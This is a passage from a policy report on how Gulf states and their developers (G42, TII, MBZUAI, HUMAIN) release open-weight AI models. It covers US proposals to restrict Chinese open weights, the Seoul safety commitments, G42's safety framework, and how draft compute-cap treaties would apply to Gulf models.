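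The industry replied on 24 July with a three-page letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) counted 25 companies at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) records that the list later grew to 235 and included OpenAI, which does sell such access. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" but never mentioned China. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that a broad community can find and fix flaws in open ones. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrower laws against unlawful copying.

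Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He preferred tighter limits on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation and stronger safety testing for all models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely that it helps attackers more.

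Forlini doubted everyone's motives. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and companies like Replit, which builds products on other developers' models, get cheaper suppliers. But the case against a ban does not depend on the signatories' good faith, because an American ban would take Kimi K3 away from law-abiding American companies and leave it with every criminal and foreign government that had downloaded it. In August, Tech Policy Press sensibly argued that a ban would be a terrible idea but that open models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk.

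By early December there was no public sign of a general ban or of sanctions against Moonshot. Sharma wrote in September that every restriction Congress had passed concerned the government's own purchases. The December 2025 defence bill, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma also doubted that a ban on downloads would be lawful. The administration has not ruled out any of the measures it considered.

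### What a restriction would mean for humain-m3

A purchasing ban like the one Congress has passed would barely affect a Saudi model built on a Chinese base model. It could reduce HUMAIN's sales to American agencies and their contractors, which are not its main market.

Liability for hosting would do more harm. Hugging Face would have to decide whether humain-m3 counted as Chinese, and so would Amazon and Microsoft if they offered it to their customers. The answer would depend on how the order defined a Chinese model. The drafters would have a precedent for a broad definition, because the Diffusion Rule kept its controls on foreign models even after someone had fine-tuned them. Cautious companies would probably refuse to host the model until the government told them they could. HUMAIN could still offer it on its own platform in Saudi Arabia, but the model would then win few users abroad.

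Putting MiniMax on the Entity List would require a licence to send it American goods or technology, but would not make it illegal to use a file that MiniMax had already published, so HUMAIN could keep running the model. However, a new joint training project might involve giving MiniMax's engineers controlled American technology, and HUMAIN's chip suppliers would become nervous about the relationship.

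Financial sanctions on MiniMax would cause the most legal trouble. An American statute protects existing "informational materials" from such sanctions, and according to *Harvard Law Review*, AI models arguably qualify, so people might still be free to download the published weights. The protection would not clearly cover a contract for a new version. It also would not help a Saudi bank that needed MiniMax's written permission to use the model, because a bank that does business in dollars would be reluctant to deal with a sanctioned company. Unless HUMAIN can give that permission itself, its largest potential customers might be able to download the model but not lawfully use it.

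Washington may not need any of these measures, because informal pressure could be enough. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. HUMAIN's combination of model and chips is less provocative, but the company wants far more American chips than it has received. An American official could bring up humain-m3 when discussing its next licence, without putting anything in writing.

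According to a report that Sharma cites, Beijing is also considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models. If it imposed them, HUMAIN would keep MiniMax-M3 but might have to find another base for its next model.

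## Why Gulf states release weights, and what they have said about limits

For now, the main limits on Gulf releases are those developers accept voluntarily. G42 and TII both made a safety pledge in 2024 that could in principle stop a release. Whether they would keep it despite serious losses depends partly on what they gain from publishing.

### What developers gain by publishing

Gulf officials and executives give many reasons for building AI models and data centres, but fewer for releasing a model's weights for free after paying to develop it.

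International standing explains why Gulf states release weights. When TII dropped the royalties on Falcon 40B in 2023, it called the model the world's top-ranked in the headline of its announcement. The ranking came from a leaderboard that closed models could not enter, so TII had to release the weights to top it. TII also got some diplomatic credit later. When the UK government announced new safety commitments by AI companies in May 2024, it singled out TII and the Chinese developer Zhipu before listing all the signatories. Britain wanted to show that the agreement reached beyond the West, and TII was useful for that because Falcon had made the institute known.

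A model can be well known without being widely used. Download counts on Hugging Face measure use only roughly, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times and a single download can serve a million people. But some gaps are too large for this to explain. The ALLaM preview had about 11,000 downloads in a recent month, while the most popular small models from Alibaba and Meta get millions. ALLaM is an unflattering example for the Gulf states, because it is an old preview aimed mainly at one language and is less well known than Falcon and K2.

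How often other developers build on a model is a better measure, because building on it takes effort and ties their work to it. Gulf developers have themselves built on foreign models. MBZUAI based the first K2 Think on one from Alibaba, and HUMAIN had humain-m3 built on one from MiniMax. When Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate the break-in of July 2026, it used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Before K2 Horizon, open release seems to have earned Gulf models respect without making them developers' first choice. K2 Horizon was not available for any of these projects and might do better.

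Recruitment is a plausible motive, but there is less direct evidence for it. Most of the UAE's AI specialists studied abroad and could leave again. Researchers build careers on work that others can see, and those at MBZUAI can show a model's data, code and checkpoints as well as its test scores. Closed laboratories recruit well by paying more, so openness probably matters more to a university than to G42.

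Serving Arabic speakers is a good reason to train a model but a weak reason to release its weights, because people can use the model through an app, which is how HUMAIN offers ALLaM 34B. TII has also been less open with its Arabic models than with its others, the opposite of what one would expect if language were the main reason for releasing weights. The best counterexample is Jais 2, a large Arabic model whose developers did release the weights.

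Independence from foreign suppliers is a similarly weak reason to release weights. A ministry can protect itself from being cut off by using anyone's open weights, including Alibaba's, and MBZUAI would be just as independent if it kept K2 Horizon on a private server. The Gulf states need other developers' strong open models to remain available in case their own fall behind, and they need powerful governments not to ban them. They therefore have a reason to defend open weights politically even if they publish little themselves.

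G42 also sells computing. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that Peng Xiao argued at a Dubai conference in October that the country could export intelligence instead of energy. A country with plenty of power can use it to run AI models and sell the output abroad over cables. Free models help a company in this business because customers who pay nothing for the model have more to spend on running it. Core42 sells access to what Kiril Evtimov, then its chief executive, called "the latest open-weight AI models", and advertises speeds of up to 3,000 tokens a second per user.

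But G42 has only a weak commercial reason to publish its own models. Customers can run a published model on anyone's servers, so K2 Horizon could just as easily bring business to a data centre in Frankfurt as to one in the UAE. G42 also benefits from closed models, because it is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI.

Standing and recruitment therefore best explain the releases themselves. Gulf developers would still have both motives under a limit that applied only to the most dangerous models, as long as they could publish something impressive below it. A limit low enough to allow only small models would remove both motives, because small models attract little attention when Chinese companies give away much larger ones.

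### The Seoul commitments

G42 and TII were among 16 organisations that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

Each organisation promised to decide in advance which severe risks from its models would be intolerable, and to set thresholds for them. It would assess its models before deploying them and, where appropriate, during training, and take whatever measures were needed to keep the risks below the thresholds. If no measures were enough, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

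The pledge does not address whether developers may publish weights. They promise to protect "unreleased model weights", which implies that they will release others. But publishing a model almost certainly counts as deploying it, and the pledge is harder to meet for a developer that publishes. G42 can count monitoring and filters as safeguards if it serves a model from its own machines, but once TII publishes a Falcon model, the only safeguard left is the model's trained refusals, which users can remove.

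In other respects the pledge is easy to keep, because it is voluntary and each developer chooses its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. For most signatories, the government would be an outside adviser. But TII belongs to its home government, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so an Emirati official who objected to a release might be objecting to a superior's project.

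The pledge also covers only frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as the field advances. Falcon-H1R solves contest mathematics that the best models of May 2024 could not, yet it is nowhere near the frontier of 2026. A developer that stays two years behind the leaders could keep publishing more and more capable models without the pledge ever applying. A dangerous level of skill at designing pathogens is still dangerous two years later, although by then another developer may already have published a model with the same skill, and withholding a second one would do less good.

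TII has not done everything it promised. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, still included TII among the organisations without one in December 2025. TII could reply that it has nothing to put in a framework because it makes no frontier models, but it made none when it signed either, and METR offers a sample framework written for "pre-frontier" developers.

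*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty eventual signatories that failed to publish. METR's list shows that two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, had published something related. The other six were TII, France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, and three Chinese developers.

MiniMax, one of the three Chinese signatories, joined after the summit. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN had not signed, but it says MiniMax trained humain-m3. If so, the company that trained the model had promised not to develop or deploy intolerably risky models, but had not published the risk thresholds that promise depends on. HUMAIN has promised safety training before it releases the weights, but has not said what test result would make it cancel the release.

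### G42's safety framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris deadline. G42 says METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, helped develop the framework.

G42's framework starts with thresholds for two dangerous abilities, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes in detail. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory knowledge of biology develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons that do substantially more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 says it may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also watch for models that could automate AI research, which G42's two thresholds don't cover.

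As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 has to apply stronger deployment safeguards, which protect against misuse of the product, and stronger security safeguards, which protect the weights from theft.

| Level | Deployment safeguards | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant risk, with "potential for open-source release" |
| 2 | Determined users cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful attacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are very unlikely to get the weights |
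| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated jailbreaks | Security resists concerted theft attempts with state support |
| 4 | Safeguards resist jailbreaks attempted with state support | Security resists concerted theft attempts with state support |

If G42 cannot reach the deployment level a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it cannot reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

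G42 has in effect adopted a release rule based on what a model can do. Its public summary mentions open release only at the first security level. The second level seems to rule it out, because it requires that terrorists be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights, and they could download weights posted on Hugging Face. Deployment level 2 also seems to rule out open release, because it lists real-time monitoring and prompt filtering, which work only while G42 runs the model.

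If G42 trained a model that could break into a power company's network with little human help, tests would show that it had reached the cyber threshold. G42 would then have to move it to a higher security level. It could still sell access through Core42, with filters on requests and a record of who made them, but it could not publish the weights without breaking its own rules. Inception helped release Jais 2's weights after the framework came out. If the framework covers Inception, G42 presumably judged Jais 2 to be at level 1, which is reasonable for an Arabic model well behind the best of its time.

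Google DeepMind's framework explicitly allows weaker security for a dangerous model if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. G42's levels include no such exception. Meta, which is known in AI for publishing weights, lets the security measures for moderate-risk models depend on how it plans to release them. G42's written rules therefore leave it less room to publish a dangerous model than two of the largest American developers have.

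G42's framework is one of only six, out of twelve published, that contain all nine elements METR looked for, such as capability thresholds and conditions for stopping development. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead assessed how specific the commitments are, scoring the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 with its framework, so they had no obvious reason to judge it harshly. Anthropic scored highest, with only 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18.

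Stelling and colleagues' main complaint, that companies use words nobody can measure, fits G42 well. For example, testers could disagree about whether a cyberattack would cause "critical damage". G42 also describes security levels 3 and 4 in nearly identical terms, so it is hard to say what it would have to add when a model moved from one to the other. They also found that most companies had no executive clearly responsible for risk. G42 scored 25 per cent on that criterion because it mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail, while more than half the companies scored zero.

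G42 planned to phase in the framework, setting up its governance board and basic security in the first six months, expanding testing and monitoring in the next six, and bringing in outside collaborators after a year. It also promised annual transparency reports, which would be the best evidence of whether G42 had tested a model such as Jais 2 before release, and what it found. Outsiders need such evidence to judge whether G42 follows the framework.

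The framework binds only G42. MBZUAI, which published the Gulf's most capable open model, was not among the Seoul signatories or the twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. It reports its safety tests but has not publicly committed to hold back a model that gets a particular result, so K2 Horizon's weaker cybersecurity score did not oblige it to withhold the weights.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

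G42 joined Nvidia's alliance for open models on 27 July 2026, the day the alliance launched. The launch-day list of partners in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) does not include G42, but Nvidia's longer list of more than a hundred names now includes it among the "inaugural partners". TII, MBZUAI and HUMAIN are on neither list, though HUMAIN's partners Mistral and Cohere are on the longer one.

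In the full post, which The National (2026) quotes, Xiao calls frontier open models "an essential part of that future, alongside frontier closed models", and asks for security, trust and "sovereign control" to be designed in from the start. One would expect this position from a company that rents computing to developers of both open and closed models, and it also fits the independence motive. Xiao did not promise that G42 would publish a frontier model, and joining the alliance does not seem to require it.

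The alliance's founding statement argues that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. It warns governments that "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems would weaken defence and concentrate power in a few closed providers. It also calls for strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and quick fixes for flaws. A developer could agree with all of this and still withhold a particular model after testing it, so G42's membership does not formally contradict its own framework.

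In practice the two conflict. The alliance wants open models good enough to help defenders against the most capable attackers. Such models need much of the same skill as an attacker, such as spotting a flaw in unfamiliar code and working out how to exploit it. In June 2026 American officials restricted Anthropic's best models because of this ability. A frontier model from G42 would therefore probably reach the company's cyber threshold, and G42 would have to withhold the weights or rewrite the framework. It has not had to choose, because it has not published a model that capable.

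Nvidia's statement describes what several members are contributing, from file formats to tools that scan for bugs, but describes none from G42. For now, G42's membership is mainly a political position. It requires little of G42 and puts the company on the side of its largest supplier in an argument about American law.

| Organisation | Seoul commitments | Published safety framework, December 2025 | Open Secure AI Alliance |
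|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Signed May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| TII | Signed May 2024 | No | Not listed |
| MBZUAI | Not a signatory | Not on METR's list | Not listed |
| HUMAIN | Not a signatory | Not on METR's list | Not listed |
| MiniMax | Joined later | No | Not listed |

### What the two governments have said

None of these commitments binds the UAE or Saudi Arabia as a state. TII's commitment comes closest because TII is a government body, but it signed as a developer in a list of companies, and only for its own models. Abu Dhabi made no promise on behalf of MBZUAI.

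Governments made a separate and weaker statement on the second day of the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that they agreed to work together to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to make their safety tests compatible. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both signed, as they had the Bletchley Declaration at the first summit in 2023. The statement set no thresholds, but any that governments later agree on could become the basis for a rule on releasing weights.

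Four months later, Sheikh Tahnoon and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, issued a joint statement on AI. Its opening, reproduced in the UAE Embassy's *Equitable AI is Key to Our Future* (2024), refers to the two presidents' common vision of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Diplomats routinely used those three adjectives at the time, and almost any policy on open weights could be justified with them.

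Some international texts favour open AI. The UAE signed the declaration of the February 2025 Paris summit, which called for AI to be open as well as safe. Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The UN General Assembly's Global Digital Compact, adopted without a vote in September 2024, includes open AI models among the digital public goods that countries should help to develop. Neither text addresses models that might be too dangerous to publish, so a government can support both without committing itself to oppose limits on releasing weights.

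Emirati ministers have talked about other risks. At the Dubai conference where Xiao spoke in October 2026, the minister of state for AI warned of disruption to the public and private sectors. That sounds more like a concern about jobs and institutions than about who can download a model.

None of these statements includes an Emirati or Saudi position on a treaty limiting the release of weights. It is unclear whether either government took one at the Delhi summit in February 2026 or in UN talks. Saudi Arabia has published only one small model, so it would have fewer releases to give up than the UAE, but a treaty that also bound China could deprive HUMAIN of the open weights it builds on. The UAE has more to lose in reputation. However, G42, an Emirati company, has already accepted the principle of withholding dangerous models, so the UAE's diplomats could support a limit based on dangerous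 abilities without asking the company to change its policy. They would find it harder to speak for MBZUAI, whose reputation rests on publishing everything.

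## How limits set by training compute would affect Gulf models

Neither Gulf government has said what it thinks of a treaty limiting open release, but researchers have written drafts, and we can tell which Gulf models they would cover from the limits they set on training compute. The drafts use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do until it exists.

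*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for limits based on training compute, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 does so above 10²⁶, but neither law forbids them to publish those models. American officials also chose 10²⁶ for their unenforced control on closed weights.

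### What two draft treaties would forbid

The blunter draft is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil. It would have every state prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a set threshold of training compute. Publishing weights transfers them to everyone, so the ban would cover open release. The ban on possession would also cover copies that people had already downloaded. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to stop its universities from keeping Falcon 180B on their servers.

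The more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate ban, starting at 10²³ operations, would apply to further training of finished models, including those that predate the agreement.

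MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, but argues that knowing the danger exists is reason enough to slow down. It set the lower threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and says negotiators could change both thresholds. One reader warned that politicians might dismiss a threshold of 10²⁴ because existing laws do not treat models trained with that much computation as frontier models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) continued to promote the draft in May, but when conference proceedings published the draft in July, Scher and colleagues still acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

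The MIRI draft has no article on releasing weights. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using existing open models, and try only to prevent large modifications to them. Falcon 180B and K2 Horizon could therefore stay online. A developer could apparently also publish a new model that the inspectors had let it train.

The draft could restrict what developers publish alongside a model more than it restricts the model itself. Members would have to stop anyone from publishing prohibited research, which could include methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. MBZUAI publishes its training code and logs, and TII has described in detail how it combined attention with state-space layers. Publishing similar work in future could be illegal even if releasing the weights were legal. MBZUAI might then be able to release only the weights, a practice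 it criticises in others.

### Gulf models measured against the limits

Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹², or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. These figures are estimates because the formula ignores failed runs and some of the computation for attention.

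| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 33.6 billion | about 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | about 12 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23 billion | roughly 5 to 16 trillion | 0.7 to 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Probably 10²⁴ |
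| Jais 2 70B | 70 billion | about 2.2 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | None, narrowly |
| ALLaM 7B preview | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | None |
| humain-m3, Arabic training only | 23 billion | 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ | None |

The K2-V2 figure comes from the earlier estimate of a month and a half on about 3,200 chips. The K2 Horizon figure is rougher. At four bytes per token, MBZUAI's 21.6 terabytes of training data would hold about 5 trillion tokens, or perhaps three times as many if the files are compressed. The model would cross 10²⁴ operations at about 7 trillion tokens and 10²⁵ at about 72 trillion. K2 Horizon, MBZUAI's largest model, may therefore have taken less computation than its 70-billion-parameter predecessor. The Jais 2 figure assumes that the team trained on each of its 624 billion Arabic tokens once and that these made up 28 per cent of all training tokens.

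A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 20 times the compute of K2-V2, would affect none of these models. A threshold of 10²⁵ would also affect none, unless it counted the compute used for humain-m3's base model. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover the largest models from both TII and MBZUAI. Nearly all the others would need the inspectors' approval under the MIRI draft. One of the few exceptions is the smallest Falcon-H1, which took about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations.

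Training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Falcon 180B, which is over the 10²⁴-operation threshold, scored only 54 per cent on a test of school arithmetic. The 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 is under the threshold, at about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, yet the reasoning version TII built on it solves most problems in a hard mathematics contest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer could have matched Falcon 180B three years later with one twenty-seventh of the compute. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models every year, which is why the draft also restricts research and lets officials lower the thresholds.

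### Whether the base model's compute counts

HUMAIN's announcement, as carried by GDN Online, gives "more than" a trillion tokens for the Arabic training, so 1.4 × 10²³ is a minimum. That figure covers only the training added to MiniMax-M3, and a rule has to specify whether MiniMax's earlier computation also counts.

When MiniMax launched M3, it did not say how many tokens the model was trained on, but it said it could now scale its training data to around 100 trillion tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 29.2 trillion tokens for the previous model. M3's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations if it used the same number, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ if it used 100 trillion. Across these two cases, the Arabic training would be between 1 and 3.5 per cent of the whole.

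If a compute limit counts only new training, humain-m3 qualifies as a small model despite its 428 billion parameters. A developer could then take the most powerful open model, train it a little further and publish the result without restriction. Counting the base model's training too would prevent this, but HUMAIN would need figures from MiniMax to prove that it had complied. A student who briefly fine-tuned MiniMax-M3 would also count as releasing a model trained with at least 4 × 10²⁴ operations, even though the original weights were already public.

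SDAIA's 70-billion-parameter ALLaM slightly exceeds MIRI's main limit, but only if the count includes Meta's earlier training of Llama 2, the model ALLaM was built on. SDAIA's own training took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, and Meta's brings the total to about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

The MIRI draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, which doesn't include the base model's compute. humain-m3 would exceed this limit by about 40 per cent. HUMAIN could have complied by stopping at about 720 billion tokens. The downloadable ALLaM took more compute than humain-m3's Arabic training, but SDAIA trained it from scratch, so the lower limit would not apply and inspectors could have approved it. The difference is reasonable, since training a strong model on another trillion tokens produces a far more capable model than training a small one on several trillion.

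The draft seems to apply the limit to each training run separately. If so, HUMAIN could have split its Arabic training into two runs that were each under the limit, although inspectors would have had to approve both and would probably have noticed. A better rule would apply the limit to the total compute used for training since the base model's release.

None of these methods counts the computation behind synthetic data. MBZUAI trained K2-V2 partly on reasoning written by Chinese and American models, but K2-V2's total excludes the computation used to train those models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts also disagree about whether thresholds should include the computation used to improve and run a model after its main training.

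### What 35,000 chips could train

Each of the GB300 chips that the U.S. Department of Commerce approved for G42 and HUMAIN performs at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for training. If training runs at 40 per cent of that rate, either company's 35,000 chips would perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days.

| Threshold | 35,000 GB300s | One rack of 72 GB300s |
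|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 8 hours | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ | 3.3 days | 4.4 years |
| 10²⁶ | 33 days | 44 years |

These times assume that all the chips have arrived, work together in one place and do nothing else. A real project would also need time for experiments and repairs. But Nvidia sells the GB300 as a module containing two processors, and if the department was counting modules, the times would be half as long. It seems more likely that the department was counting single processors, because Just Security's estimate of 100 megawatts for 35,000 chips comes to less than 3 kilowatts each. Using 8-bit arithmetic could also roughly halve the time, but it would not help a developer stay within the MIRI limits, because the draft counts operations whatever their precision.

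Either company could therefore exceed any of these thresholds with the chips approved on a single day in November 2025, if it also had a suitable model and enough data. A model the size of K2 Horizon would have to train on about 725 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the developer would need a much larger model, such as one using 400 billion parameters per token and trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

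### Whether chip supply could enforce a limit

Chip suppliers could help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ much more easily than one of 10²⁴. Reaching 10²⁶ within a few months takes thousands of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate any data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. The chips approved for G42 alone equal about 88,000 H100s. But one rack of GB300s, equal to about 180 H100s, could reach 10²⁴ in five months. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a missing rack would be hard to trace.

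The MIRI draft would therefore require members to control sales and also to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (seven GB300s would be enough) in a declared site open to inspectors.

Denying new chips to a developer that broke a limit would work slowly, because the developer could keep using the chips it had until they wore out or became obsolete. The US government also gave up some of its power over G42 in July 2026 by lifting a licence requirement, although it could restore it.

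An agreement that included China would make the threat to withhold chips much stronger. If Washington refused to supply HUMAIN today, the company could at least ask Huawei. Under the draft, members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to everyone else, so a Gulf state that stayed out would lose both American and Chinese suppliers.

### What each state would lose and might want in return

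A limit of 10²⁵ or above would only prevent the Gulf states from publishing much larger models later. A limit of 10²⁴ would end Abu Dhabi's biggest releases. MBZUAI would be affected most, while TII, which already specialises in small models, could adapt more easily. The UAE would also lose money as an investor in foreign AI companies, whose value depends partly on the expectation of larger models. G42 could still sell computing, since the draft lets people run existing models, but its customers would probably need fewer new chips.

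Saudi Arabia would suffer mainly from the limit on further training, because HUMAIN's quickest way to a strong Arabic model is to have someone adapt a foreign one.

Both states would want a guaranteed chip supply, which the draft largely offers to members. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering security to persuade states to join. That should appeal to the UAE, where Iran attacked data centres this year. Saudi Arabia could ask for an exemption for Arabic training, since the draft lets its technical body authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe.

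The Gulf states would also want a say in the rules. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and the head of the technical body could change the thresholds for 30 days without a vote. According to the draft, states with particular leverage over AI may join the council later. The UAE could argue that its money and electricity give it that leverage.

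The attraction of a universal cap for the Gulf is that it would stop American and Chinese developers from pulling further ahead, because new models everywhere would be limited to a size that MBZUAI can already train. Under a rule that restricted only open release, OpenAI could pull further ahead by training larger closed models, while MBZUAI would have to give up the open releases that make it distinctive.

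### Data centres as verifiers

Data centre operators already hold much of the information needed to check a compute limit. Without looking at the model, they can calculate the most computation a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented and the speed of each chip. A customer renting 1,000 GB300s for ten days could perform at most about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and more realistically about 9 × 10²³. But a customer can rent from several companies at once, so someone would have to combine their records.

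G42's pilot system for American officials, which tracks each job on its chips, could provide part of this. It would also have to distinguish training from answering users' questions. Scher and colleagues propose measuring power use and network traffic, rerunning a sample of declared jobs, and sometimes limiting the connections between chips, because training moves far more data between them than answering questions does.

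Gulf hosts could not check the training compute of every Gulf model. The Jais 2 team trained in California, and MBZUAI probably trained K2-V2 outside the UAE, so American operators would have to do some of the checking. Outsiders could help by comparing the compute MBZUAI declares with the data, logs and checkpoints it publishes, but they have no such records for humain-m3.

The draft would also bring Chinese inspectors into G42's data centres. The company has spent years keeping China out of them to make them acceptable to the American government. American officials would have to trust the inspectors not to learn anything useful about the chips or their users. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, which might be enough to address this concern.

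Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could move important AI infrastructure to a third country, which could seize or destroy it if one of them left the agreement. The Gulf has the land, energy and money for this, and Saudi Arabia has maintained working relations with both powers. But after the UAE supported an American war, Beijing would hardly regard it as neutral, and neither power would want its best machines within range of Iranian missiles. The Gulf states also train models, so they would be supervising their own competitors. They seem better suited to hosting supervised data centres than to guarding those of the United States and China.

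### Release from outside the agreement

If Saudi Arabia refused to join, a developer in California could send a forbidden weight file to Riyadh, where someone could release it with a single upload from an ordinary server. Even if the Gulf states joined, some other government might not, since the Center for a New American Security counted government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to 华尔街见闻.

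This objection is very strong against a rule that limits only release. Companies would still train powerful closed models, and a single thief or dissatisfied employee could leak one. A government that wanted to publish a model could also do so quietly and blame a leak. The MIRI draft is less vulnerable because it stops developers from training such models. A state outside the agreement would have to train its own, and members would refuse to sell it chips. It could still rent chips inside member states under supervision, though Scher and colleagues say members could ban that too.

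The draft would be less effective against a state that already has the chips. If all 35,000 of its GB300s had arrived, HUMAIN could train another model the size of Falcon-H1 34B in little more than a day. Under the draft, only members may run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would cover a new Falcon-H1 34B, but a threat to bomb Riyadh over a mid-sized Arabic model would not be credible, and the draft requires any action to be proportionate. The threat is more credible at 10²⁶ FLOP, where a violation would also be easier to detect.

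A state could also join, stockpile chips and then leave. The draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice and have its large clusters removed or disabled, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

The Gulf states are unlikely to refuse a limit on training compute if Washington and Beijing both support it, because they rely on foreign chips and, in the UAE's case, close military ties with the United States. If China stayed out, Saudi Arabia could refuse more easily. HUMAIN could keep commissioning models from Chinese companies, which could train and publish them without using any chip that Washington controls.
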